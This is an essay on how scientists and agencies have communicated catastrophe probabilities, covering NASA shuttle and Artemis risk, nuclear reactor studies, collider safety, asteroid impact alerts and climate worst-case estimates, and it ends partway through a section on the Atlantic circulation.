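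Fear of the public was probably only part of the reason. Jones's earlier paper, *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions* (2015), attributes the change to conservative failure rates, which had produced an incorrect and very low estimate of the chance of success. It also describes Robert Lusser, a German rocket engineer who had shown that the reliability of a chain of parts is the product of the parts' reliabilities. Based on such calculations, Lusser announced that the moon plans would fail, and he went home to Germany. According to Jones, after Apollo succeeded, its head of reliability and safety concluded that "Statistics don't count for anything."

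### One in 100 or one in 100,000

That attitude carried over to the space shuttle, where managers replaced the failure estimates they had. Jones describes a contractor's study that found that solid-fuel boosters failed about 1 time in 40. The NASA sponsor decided to assume 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000 instead, as a matter of "engineering judgment". Air Force reviewers found no quantitative justification for the change.

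In January 1986 a booster seal failed on the shuttle Challenger, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, states that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

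Feynman checked the claim against past flights. About 1 in 25 solid-fuel rockets had failed (121 of nearly 2,900). He thought the rate might be 1 in 50 without the early flights of new designs, and below 1 in 100 with careful inspection, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. Each shuttle had two boosters, which roughly doubled the risk of a booster failure. NASA officials had argued that unmanned rockets were a poor guide because the shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

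The shuttle flew 135 missions and lost two crews, a rate of 1 in 68, so the engineers' estimate was about right. Feynman lost nothing by publishing it and became something of a public hero, but he was a Nobel laureate from outside the agency. The engineers had given the same estimate inside NASA, where it changed little.

Jones calls the Apollo-era retreat from risk analysis the ultimate cause of both shuttle disasters. Without a calculation of the risk, he argues, designers dropped the crew escape system and put a fragile spacecraft beside its fuel tanks. His claim is plausible but probably too strong. NASA was also designing to a tight budget, and managers who could turn an estimate of 1 in 40 into 1 in 10,000 might have lowered any other estimate too.

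After Challenger, NASA returned to probabilistic risk assessment. A paper published by the National Academies argued that risk curves, with the evidence behind them, would help the agency build confidence with Congress and the public. According to the Colorado broadcaster KRDO, NASA published odds of losing a crew in the shuttle era and for many later missions, including 1 in 125 for the Orion spacecraft before its uncrewed test around the moon in 2022.

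In March 2026, before Artemis II was due to carry four astronauts around the moon, NASA declined to give an accident probability. "I wouldn't actually put a number on it," Lori Glaze, an acting associate administrator, told reporters (Wall, 2026, *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*). John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said there was too little data. He said the agency's models ranked tiny meteoroids and orbital debris as the biggest danger to crews, although the last two bad events had happened on the way up.

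Honeycutt's reason for withholding a number is better than the one in the Apollo story, because he doubted the number itself and said so publicly. But numbers still reached the news. Under repeated questioning, he mentioned that about half of new rockets had succeeded on their first flight. That same week, NASA's inspector general published a 1-in-30 risk for the planned landing missions and put Apollo's at 1 in 10. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* gives the comparable shuttle figure as 1 in 70. Artemis II launched on April 1, according to The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* (2026).

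### The reactor studies

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1957 it wanted Congress to limit what reactor owners would have to pay after an accident, because private insurers would not cover the whole risk. It asked Brookhaven National Laboratory for a worst-case estimate. The study, WASH-740, described an accident that would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage.

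WASH-740, Brookhaven's 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission, estimated the deaths and damage that would follow if a major reactor accident happened. It stated that nobody could know the exact probability of one, but reported experts' guesses for a large release of radioactivity, which ran from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion per reactor per year. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that September and capped liability at $560 million, 8% of the study's worst-case damage estimate. Publishing the study therefore got the Commission the law it wanted, but opponents of nuclear power quoted the worst-case figure of 3,400 deaths for years afterwards, usually without the probabilities.

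In 1964, with the law coming up for renewal, the Commission asked Brookhaven to update the 1957 study, hoping that safer designs would produce a milder result. But reactors had become several times larger since then, and the new worst-case estimate was about 45,000 deaths. Nobody could produce a convincing probability for it. The Commission never published the update. In 1965 it told Congress, without giving the figures, that the consequences would be no smaller than in the 1957 study and might be greater.

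The working papers came out in 1973, after critics threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act. The Commission then had to defend both the projected death toll and its eight years of silence about it. One draft had compared the size of the possible disaster area to that of Pennsylvania. A physicist makes the same comparison in *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident. The film opened in March 1979, twelve days before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

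The Commission had meanwhile tried to supply the missing probability. It hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead a study. He and a staff of about sixty used fault trees to trace the failures that could melt a reactor's core. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the Commission's regulatory role, published their final report, WASH-1400, in October 1975. Boyer calls it the first modern probabilistic risk assessment. Stamatelatos and colleagues say the nuclear industry took up the method "almost as a last resort in defense of its very existence."

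Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and expected most meltdowns to kill few people or none. Most people relied on the executive summary rather than the technical volumes. It compared a person's yearly chance of dying from various causes: 1 in 4,000 for car accidents, 1 in 2 million for lightning and 1 in 5 billion for accidents at 100 nuclear plants. The nuclear figure counted only deaths soon after an accident, and left out later cancers, which outnumbered early deaths by more than ten to one in the study's worst case.

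Critics in Congress pressed for a review, and the NRC appointed a group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In September 1978 the group praised the method and wanted regulators to use it more. But it found that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty, and it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It also called the executive summary a poor description of Rasmussen's report. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable.

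On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The containment building held, and almost no radiation escaped. US power reactors had by then run for about 400 reactor-years, so at a rate of 1 meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one was about 2%. The accident is a reason to suspect that the true rate was higher, although a single accident can't refute the estimate.

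The study's qualitative findings held up better. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. Boyer says that the study went unused until Three Mile Island, when it offered insights into the accident that other methods could not easily provide. The withdrawal two months earlier came too late to have caused the accident. The longer neglect may have contributed, but the team had analysed two other reactor designs, and nobody can say that closer reading would have prevented the accident.

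Rasmussen kept his chair at MIT and in 1985 received the Enrico Fermi Award, a high US government honour for work on energy. The regulator suffered most of the reputational damage, because it had let a reassuring comparison replace an uncertain calculation and then had to disown the comparison in public.

### Colliders and the word "zero"

In 1999 Brookhaven was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine for smashing gold nuclei together. Newspapers picked up a speculation that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists to investigate. Busza, Jaffe and colleagues concluded that known physics all but excluded this, and noted that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the moon for billions of years without destroying it.

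Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), three physicists with ties to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, made a related argument from the rarity of exploding stars. In *Will Relativistic Heavy-Ion Colliders Destroy Our Planet?*, they put the chance of disaster below 2 in 100 million and considered this safe enough.

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004). He multiplied the limit by the world's population, then six billion:

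0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths

No laboratory would get permission for an experiment that it expected to kill 120 bystanders, yet the Brookhaven group's most cautious limit on the risk was compatible with 60,000 expected deaths. Kent calculated that, to be consistent with ordinary radiation safety rules, the risk could be no more than about one in a million billion per year, even if future generations were given no value.

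Kent's figure of 120 is an upper bound. The survival of the moon can show only that the risk is below some level, and the true risk may be far lower or zero. Kent acknowledged that the physicists were relying mainly on theory, but he objected that they had presented the bound as sufficient reassurance by itself. The Brookhaven group dropped that suggestion from its later drafts.

CERN, by contrast, told its staff to say that the probability of its larger machine, the Large Hadron Collider, destroying the world was zero, rather than very small. Its chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, described these instructions to Elizabeth Kolbert for her New Yorker article *Crash Course* (2007), before the collider opened. The advice makes some sense as public relations, since many listeners take "very small" to mean "possible". Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist who had looked into the risk from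 RHIC, had already complained that many of his colleagues worried more about the public effect of their words than about complete objectivity.

Zero is hard to defend as a statement of belief. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* that a safety argument may itself contain a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an argument implies a risk of one in a billion but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the risk would be 1 in 10,000 if the argument were flawed. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 0.001 × 0.0001, or one in 10 million, a hundred times the risk the argument implies. A physicist can reasonably answer that several independent arguments support the same conclusion, which makes the remaining doubt tiny, but it is still not zero.

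CERN said the risk from its Large Hadron Collider was zero, but two opponents still sued in Hawaii in 2008 to stop it. The judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. Publishing upper limits on the probability of a catastrophe doesn't seem to have hurt Brookhaven, the American laboratory that built RHIC. The collider started up in 2000, and the laboratory's director, John Marburger, became the president's science adviser the following year.

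### Asteroids

On March 11, 1998, Brian Marsden, who ran the international clearing house for asteroid observations, announced that a mile-wide asteroid called 1997 XF11 would pass very close to the Earth in October 2028. He called a collision unlikely but "not entirely out of the question", without giving a percentage. The announcement made front pages around the world. Within a day, astronomers had found the asteroid on photographs from 1990, recalculated its path, and concluded that it would miss by about 600,000 miles. Two specialists at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory added that, even based on Marsden's original data, there was essentially no chance of a collision.

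Colleagues sharply criticised Marsden for not checking with them first. He replied that people had looked for the old photographs only because of his announcement. He kept his post until 2006, so the damage was to his pride and perhaps to the field, whose first major warning had been a false alarm.

Keeping quiet was also risky. A year later an Italian team calculated a one-in-a-billion chance that another asteroid, 1999 AN10, would hit Earth in 2039, and posted the paper on its website without telling the press. When others noticed the paper, they accused the team of hiding a threat.

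In June 1999 astronomers meeting in Turin adopted a scale that Richard Binzel of MIT had been developing. The Torino scale combines the probability of a collision with the energy it would release, and turns them into a whole number from 0 to 10:

| Level | Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | No hazard |
| 1 | Green | Normal; no cause for public concern |
| 2–4 | Yellow | Deserves astronomers' attention |
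| 5–7 | Orange | Threatening |
| 8–10 | Red | Certain collision, from local damage to global catastrophe |

An asteroid needs at least a 1% chance of hitting Earth to reach level 3 or 4 on the Torino scale, which rates impact hazards. The International Astronomical Union offered to have specialists review alarming results within 72 hours, and groups in California and Italy began to calculate the odds separately and compare them before publishing. Later, an international warning network agreed to issue a notice whenever an object more than ten metres across had more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth, so the decision to speak no longer rested with any single astronomer.

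These rules applied to asteroid 2024 YR4, which was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to wreck a city. In late January 2025 its chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 passed 1%, so the network sent out its notice and the asteroid went to level 3. On February 18 NASA's published figure reached 3.1%, the highest it had ever given for an object of that size or larger. Within a week the figure was below 1 in 10,000.

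Correct odds usually rise and fall like this, even though it looks like a mistake. If the asteroid's possible positions on the day form a strip 100 Earth-widths long, with the Earth somewhere inside it, the chance of a hit is about 1%. If new observations shorten the strip to 32 Earth-widths and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3%. Eventually the strip usually shrinks until the Earth is outside it, and the chance drops to zero. If the odds are correct, up to a third of the asteroids that reach 1% should go on to reach 3%. NASA and the European Space Agency explained this pattern while the number was still rising, so the drop in late February looked like something they had predicted.

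Newspapers ran plenty of "city killer" headlines about 2024 YR4, but no astronomer seems to have lost standing over it. In December 2004 the asteroid Apophis reached an impact probability of 2.7% and level 4 on the Torino scale, the highest rating so far. Further observations ruled out that impact, and there was no scandal like the one in 1998.

The agreed procedure probably helped. Marsden took the blame for a personal decision to announce, based on a calculation that others could quickly show was wrong. In 2025 two groups had published matching odds under a rule that was years old, so critics would have had to attack the rule. But asteroid trackers have other advantages. They usually get an answer within weeks, so a 3% estimate doesn't stay unresolved for decades. They also didn't create the hazard, so nobody suspects them of shading the number to protect their own work.

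Reactor analysts also had a procedure, far more elaborate than the asteroid rules, but it governed only how they calculated the probability, not how the regulator described it. NASA has had written procedures for risk assessment since 2002, yet it could still decide three weeks before a launch to leave the number out. The asteroid rules, by contrast, specify in advance when a number must be released and what wording must accompany it.

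## How have climate scientists been treated for describing worst cases?

A climate scientist who describes a worst case for 2100, unlike someone who tracks asteroids, will probably not live to see whether it happens. That depends partly on how much coal, oil and gas people burn in the meantime, and critics can call the warning alarmist for decades before the outcome is known.

### Why warming has a fat tail

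If the carbon dioxide in the air doubled and nothing else changed, the planet would eventually warm by about 1.2 °C. But warming sets off feedbacks that add to it. Melting snow uncovers darker ground, for example, and warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. If g is the share of the final warming that comes from feedbacks, the total is:

warming per doubling = 1.2 / (1 − g)

A g of 0.6 gives 3 °C of warming, the best estimate of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate panel. If scientists know g only to within 0.15, the warming could be anywhere from 2.2 °C (at 0.45) to 4.8 °C (at 0.75). The same error in g adds 1.8 °C on the high side but subtracts only 0.8 °C on the low side, so the range has a long upper tail.

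In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman estimated the probability of extreme warming. He pooled 22 studies that the IPCC had cited in 2007. Together they implied about a 5% chance that a doubling of CO2 would bring more than 7 °C of warming, and a 1% chance of more than 10 °C. The studies left out the greenhouse gases that thawing soils would release. Including an estimate for those gases raised the feedback factor, g, by only 0.067, but that turned 7 °C into 11.5 °C and 10 °C into 22.6 °C. Weitzman settled on a 5% chance of more than 10 °C and a 1% chance of more than 20 °C within about two centuries, assuming governments tightened their policies only gradually. He called these "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

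He cared less about the exact figures than about how quickly the probabilities shrink as the outcomes get worse. In a thin tail they shrink at least exponentially, and in a fat tail more slowly. An invented example shows what difference this makes to expected loss:

| Loss | Probability, thin tail | Expected loss | Probability, fat tail | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 10% | $100 billion | 10% | $100 billion |
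| $10 trillion | 0.1% | $10 billion | 2% | $200 billion |
| $100 trillion | 0.0001% | $0.1 billion | 0.4% | $400 billion |

An economist who ignored the bottom row would miss almost none of the expected loss in the thin-tailed case but more than half of it in the fat-tailed case. If the fat-tailed pattern continued through ever larger losses, the expected loss would grow without limit. Weitzman proved a version of this, the "dismal theorem", for societies that are strongly averse to ruin. To get a usable answer, he had to assume a finite value for avoiding the end of civilisation, and the answer depended heavily on that value.

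William Nordhaus of Yale, the best-known climate economist of the period, replied in several papers. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) uses the example of a planner deciding how far from an earthquake fault to allow building. As the planner considers the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000, then in 10,000, the safe distance usually levels off, even if rare earthquakes affect it a great deal, but under the dismal theorem it grows without limit.

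Nordhaus thought this result came from the peculiar assumption that the complete loss of consumption is infinitely bad. A society that believed this would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however tiny the chance of a hit. He also argued that evidence from ancient climates shows an upper limit to how sensitive the planet can be to greenhouse gases. He found "no loaded gun", although he agreed that economists must be careful to include extreme events.

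When Weitzman published a 1% chance of a planet 20 °C hotter, Nordhaus, his most prominent critic, responded with a discussion of utility functions. Nordhaus was probably right about the infinity, but Weitzman's practical point still holds because the bottom row of the table can dominate a finite sum. Weitzman's numbers now look too high, however. In 2021 the IPCC judged it very likely that a doubling of carbon dioxide would bring between 2 and 5 °C of warming, which makes 7 °C much less likely than his pooled studies did. The philosopher Corey Dethier argues that the two economists disagreed less about the evidence than about which possibilities should guide policy.

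### Hansen's 99 percent

James Hansen, who ran NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, got a rougher reception for a milder claim. On June 23, 1988, during a severe drought and with Washington at 38 °C, he told a Senate committee he was 99% confident that the world was really warming. Hansen (2021) explains in *1988* that the world had warmed by 0.4 °C in two decades, three times the 0.13 °C by which a typical year departs from the average. He put the chance of such a rise without any outside cause at under 1%. He told the committee he had only "a high degree of confidence" that greenhouse gases were responsible.

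Even sympathetic colleagues described Hansen's 99% as covering the cause of the warming as well as the warming itself. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist who testified to the House the following May, did so (Schneider, in *Global Warming*), as did RealClimate (2018), a website run by climate scientists. But a rise too large to be random could still have come from the sun. Hansen had other evidence against that, but the 99% did not come from that evidence.

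The figure concerned warming that had already happened, and Hansen did not link it to any deaths, so it was not a catastrophe probability either. Most news reports nevertheless said that he had blamed the drought on the greenhouse effect, when he had said only that warming made such events more likely. However, he had also speculated about how ocean temperatures might bring heat to the Midwest, using a model too coarse to support the idea, and he later called this a mistake.

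Jerome Namias, then the country's most respected weather forecaster, was furious. At a National Academy of Sciences meeting, he shook his fist and said he had seen Hansen "say it on television". The oceanographer Wallace Broecker phoned Hansen and asked for a written clarification to read aloud at the meeting. Hansen refused, although he assumed the Academy was considering him for membership. It elected him in 1996.

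In May 1989 climate researchers held a workshop in Amherst, Massachusetts, with an agenda built around Hansen's testimony to Congress. Science magazine headlined its report "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat". Its reporter, Richard Kerr, found that most of the critics objected to Hansen leaving out the usual qualifications, but did not think he was demonstrably wrong. One guessed that most of those present would say in a secret ballot that the warming was probably there. Another was bothered that Hansen was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves".

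This was partly ordinary criticism. Hansen's colleagues had good questions about whether growing cities had raised thermometer readings, and he answered them in a new study with a government expert on temperature records. But a scientist who privately agrees with a claim and objects to hearing it in public is enforcing a social norm. Schneider added that many of the angriest critics had never read the testimony. When researchers showed that cool Pacific water had probably driven the drought, headlines announced that the greenhouse effect was not to blame, though Hansen hadn't said it was. By September 1989 the environmental writer Donella Meadows (1989) was collecting headlines such as "High Cost of Greenhouse Hysteria".

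The White House interfered more directly. Before Hansen testified again in May 1989, its budget office ordered him to add a paragraph telling senators to treat his findings as "estimates from evolving computer models and not as reliable predictions". Hansen (2024) recounts in *Dry Gets Drier, Wet Gets Wetter, Storms Get Stronger* that he warned Senator Al Gore, who took the story to the New York Times. It led the evening news, so the attempt to weaken Hansen's warning gave it a larger audience. Within a week the administration said it would seek a climate treaty, and President George H. W. Bush signed one in 1992.

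Hansen's claim that scientists could already detect the warming turned out to be correct. His model was somewhat too sensitive, at 4.2 °C per doubling of CO2. RealClimate estimated that about 3.6 °C would have matched the next thirty years better.

### Schneider's double bind

Schneider went further than Hansen in his own 1989 testimony. He put the odds of rapid and possibly catastrophic climate change "in the first decimal place of probability", meaning at least 10%, and said that several degrees of warming within 50 years was more likely than not. The world has warmed by only about one degree since then, and the total will almost certainly not reach several degrees by 2039. Neither figure became notorious, but his reputation suffered for another remark, which contained no number.

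In the remark, which Discover magazine printed that October, Schneider said that scientists are bound to tell the whole truth, including "the ifs, ands, and buts". But he said that they are also human beings who want to reduce the risk of disaster, and that they need publicity to do so. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, and "make little mention of any doubts we might have". He called this a "double ethical bind" and said that each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest. He added, "I hope that means being both."

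Schneider's opponents preferred to quote the middle of the passage. The Economist did so in an attack on critics of the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg, leaving out the opening about the duty to tell the truth, and suspected that Schneider spoke for other scientists too. Natasha Loder (2010) returned to the episode in *sorry stephen*, shortly after his death. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon, writing in the newsletter of the American Physical Society, attributed to Schneider the sentence "Scientists should consider stretching the truth", which does not appear in the interview. Simon told the editor about the error after the issue had gone to print.

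Schneider (1996) replied in the same newsletter that he had been complaining about soundbites. His remedy was to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to back up every short interview with longer writing that includes the doubts. He also urged scientists who offer probabilities to say which ones are subjective.

The full passage supports him, but he phrased it carelessly. "We have to" sounds like advice, and a "balance" between effectiveness and honesty implies giving up some of each. He suffered little institutional damage. In 1991 he won a national award for explaining science to the public, and he spent the rest of his career at Stanford. But the shortened quotation kept circulating after his death, and people who had never heard of his 10% could use it against any climate scientist who sounded worried.

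### Signs that scientists understate

Hansen came to believe that fear of such attacks and the habits of science were making his colleagues too quiet. During a lawsuit by carmakers against California's air regulator, he testified that sea level was likely to rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. The carmakers' lawyer challenged him to "name one" glaciologist who agreed with him in public. Hansen couldn't do so on the spot, although several had told him privately that they were worried.

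In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, Hansen (2007) traced scientists' reticence to the "John Mercer effect". Mercer, a glaciologist, had warned in 1978 that burning fossil fuels could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several metres. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative, and he believed those scientists also did better at getting grants. He reported that after he published a 1981 paper on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and criticised the paper at a workshop. The lost funding was a financial penalty, but the account is Hansen's own, and the department's scientists also had technical objections.

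For Hansen, "crying wolf" brings a quick penalty through reviews of papers and grant applications, while "fiddling while Rome burns" brings none. Brysse and three colleagues, who study the history and practice of science, tested this idea against the record. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, collected reviews that had compared IPCC projections with later observations:

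| Quantity | IPCC projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level (2001 report) | Under 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 |
| Temperature (2001 report) | A range of rates | 0.33 °C in 16 years, in the upper part of the range |
| Arctic summer sea ice (2007 report) | A slower decline | Below the worst case by 2007 |
| Strongest hurricanes (2007 report) | Likely to become more intense | A later expert review broadly agreed |
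| Carbon from thawing permafrost | Left out | Would add to the warming |
| Temperature and sea level (1990 report) | Higher than later observed | An overestimate |

Brysse et al. (2013) concluded that climate scientists err "on the side of least drama" because their profession prizes restraint and demands more evidence for a shocking result than for a dull one. They thought the errors leaned toward understatement because scientists are especially afraid of exaggerating, whereas a general fear of being wrong would produce errors in both directions.

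In February 1992 NASA researchers found high levels of ozone-destroying chlorine compounds over the Arctic and warned that a large ozone hole could open that spring. The winter turned out warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. The Washington Times called the warning "the cry of the apocalyptic", and a scientist at another federal agency spoke of "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell". An Arctic hole comparable to some in the Antarctic formed in 2011.

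Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse and colleagues that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios had been worse than those the IPCC published. He believed that people stop listening to those who warn too often. The fossil fuel industry vilified Ben Santer for leading the 1995 IPCC chapter that attributed warming to human activity, and Neil Harris, another ozone researcher, thought this had made later authors more cautious.

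Brysse and colleagues' most detailed example is the sea-level range in the IPCC's 2007 report. Satellites had recently shown parts of the polar ice sheets sliding into the sea much faster than the models allowed, so the models were plainly incomplete. The IPCC's scientists calculated the rise they could, from melting and from the expansion of warmer water, and assumed that the ice would keep flowing at roughly its recent rate. This gave 18 to 59 cm by 2100, with a caveat that the range left out any rapid change in the ice flow. They could instead have used the models with warnings, tried rougher methods, or presented their total as a probable minimum.

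Newspapers reported that the IPCC had lowered its forecast. Within a few years, individual scientists were publishing estimates of up to two metres of sea-level rise. IPCC authors told Brysse and colleagues that they had made the best judgment they could on the evidence they had, and the rougher methods were so new that few had passed peer review. But leaving the most dangerous part out of a total because it can't be calculated in effect counts that part as zero.

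The IPCC later found a better way to report outcomes it could not calculate well. Its 2021 report gave a likely sea level rise of up to about one metre by 2100 under very high emissions. It stated separately that a rise of nearly two metres could not be ruled out, because ice sheets might behave in poorly understood ways.

### The case against reticence

Gavin Schmidt, who succeeded Hansen as director of the Goddard Institute, calls the evidence that scientists err on the side of least drama "weak tea". In *The best case for worst case scenarios* (2019), he argues that the ice-sheet and ozone examples show that scientists prefer what they can calculate to what they can only describe. That preference would lower estimates whenever the omitted factor is dangerous, even if nobody feared seeming dramatic. His explanation fits the 2007 sea-level range at least as well as timidity does, though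 either way the range would have misled a reader deciding how high to build a sea wall.

Schmidt also points out that plenty of scientists make dramatic forecasts. Some predicted that Arctic summer sea ice would vanish in the 2010s, based on little more than extending a curve. Schmidt was among the critics of these forecasts, and says he objected to the missing physics. He thinks the idea that scientists are reticent is popular partly because it lets people dismiss any expert who disputes the disaster they expect. The idea is also hard to disprove, since a reticent scientist is unlikely to admit to being one.

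Hansen's own paper shows why colleagues hesitated. He supposed that ice sheets would add 1 cm to sea level between 2005 and 2015 and that the amount would double every decade:

1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 + 256 = 511 cm by 2095

Hansen admitted that he couldn't prove the doubling time, but he was confident it was much closer to the truth than a straight line. Half of the projected five metres arrives in the final decade, so early measurements could hardly confirm or refute the projection. Satellite data suggest that the ice sheets added a little over 1 cm to sea level between 2015 and 2025, not the projected 2 cm. The glaciologist Tad Pfeffer, whose team had put the physical limit for the century at about two metres, thought it reasonable to consider very fast rises. But he complained on RealClimate (2008) that people were treating an untested hypothesis as a supported theory. According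 to BioEd Online, other scientists were uneasy about Hansen's impatience with scientific caution in general.

The comparisons in the table are also limited, because several of the reviews used the same data and sixteen years is a short time in climate research. From 1998 to 2012 the surface warmed more slowly than in nearly all of the IPCC's model runs, before temperatures jumped again. The Arctic ice record set in 2012 still stood in 2025. Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence* collected researchers' objections to a newspaper essay that claimed scientists had badly underestimated climate change. One of them, Alexis Berg of Harvard, wrote that the projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s.

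Climate scientists' projections of average temperature, which models handle well, show little consistent bias. Scientists have understated change most clearly in ice sheets and permafrost, the sources of the worst-case outcomes, where the physics was incomplete and the possible damage was large.

### Billions of deaths

Hansen and the IPCC were arguing about warming and sea-level rise. Estimating deaths also requires estimating harvests, migration, wars and how governments behave, and there is much less published evidence for such estimates.

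In July 2017 the journalist David Wallace-Wells published "The Uninhabitable Earth" in New York magazine. He described the famine, lethal heat and economic collapse that could follow if people made no large change to how they lived, and said he was not predicting what would happen. He cited what Hansen had called scientific reticence as one reason readers were not frightened enough. Michael Mann, a climatologist who had spent years under political attack, objected that the article exaggerated the near-term danger from frozen methane and made the situation look hopeless. Schmidt considers a methane release on that scale impossible because there isn't enough of the gas. A panel of scientists rated the article's credibility low.

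These were corrections by the experts whose work Wallace-Wells was popularising, and he responded to them. The magazine printed an annotated version with his sources, and he debated Mann at New York University. The article became the most-read in the magazine's history, and the book based on it was a bestseller. He kept his audience after publicly revising an alarming forecast downward in 2022, when he wrote in The New York Times that the likely warming this century had fallen to between two and three degrees, about half of what many had feared.

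In August 2019 Roger Hallam, a co-founder of the protest group Extinction Rebellion, told the BBC, without stating any conditions, that science predicted the death of six billion people this century. Climate scientists answered that no credible published study predicted anything like it. Activists had pointed to a remark in The Guardian by Johan Rockström, a leading Earth scientist, that a world 4 °C warmer could hardly support a billion people. The newspaper later corrected the figure to eight billion. Even as first printed, the remark was only about how many people the Earth could feed at that temperature, not how likely that temperature was or how fast the population would fall.

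Hallam's serious troubles came from other things he said and did, not from saying "six billion". In November 2019 he played down the Holocaust in an interview with the German newspaper Die Zeit, after which his German publisher stopped selling his book and Extinction Rebellion's German branch disowned him. In 2024 a British court sent him to prison for planning to block a motorway.

*Climate Endgame*, the 2022 paper by Kemp and colleagues that proposed definitions of extinction risk, gave no probability of human extinction. It called for research into how warming could cause mass death through famine, conflict and failing states, and argued that the IPCC had neglected warming above 3 °C. Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that researchers should neither understate nor overstate catastrophic risks. They pointed out that many studies already relied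 on scenarios with implausibly high emissions. Another group worried that focusing on the endgame could hinder long-term, democratic action.

Kemp and colleagues replied that catastrophic risks remained neglected and were safe to study. Both sides were partly right about the literature. Hundreds of papers estimate how extreme emissions would affect a crop or a coastline, but very few examine what happens when several harvests fail and governments start to fall. The exchange did Kemp no visible harm, and in 2025 he published a widely reviewed book on the collapse of societies.

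In January 2025 the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, Britain's professional body for people who calculate insurance and pension risks, published *Planetary Solvency* with scientists at the University of Exeter. *Planetary Solvency* classed warming of 2 °C or more by 2050 as "catastrophic", with over two billion deaths, and 3 °C or more as "extreme", with over four billion. These death tolls are conditional on that much warming occurring. The world would have to warm more than twice as fast as it does now to reach 3 °C by 2050, but 2 °C is quite possible.

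Two billion is a quarter of humanity, the same threshold that Kemp and colleagues had called partly arbitrary. The actuaries used such thresholds to define their bands and did not derive them from a model of how people would die. The economist Daniel Bressler estimated in 2021 that heat would cause about 83 million extra deaths by 2100 if the world warmed by about 4 °C. His figure leaves out famine and war, so the true toll could be far higher, but nobody has shown how 2 °C of warming would kill two billion people, over twenty times as many. The actuaries' figure had less published support than its precise place in a table suggests. They seem to have been ridiculed much less than Hallam, probably because they wrote as members of a cautious profession, in the language of risk management, and attached a temperature and a date to each band.

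### The Atlantic circulation

The most disputed recent probabilities concern the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north and keeps north-western Europe mild. If it collapsed, winters there would become much colder and rainfall would shift across the tropics. In 2021 the IPCC had medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100.

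Two years later the Danish siblings Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen, a physicist and a statistician, estimated that the collapse would probably come around the middle of the century, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095, assuming emissions continued on their current path. They searched 150 years of sea-surface temperatures from one part of the North Atlantic for fluctuations that grow larger and slower, as they do in some systems before they tip.

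Other specialists criticized the forecast's assumptions. Surface temperature is only an indirect sign of the deep current's behavior, and the mathematical model was very simple. In 2024 Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the same method to other reasonable versions of the data and got collapse dates from 2050 to beyond the year 8000.

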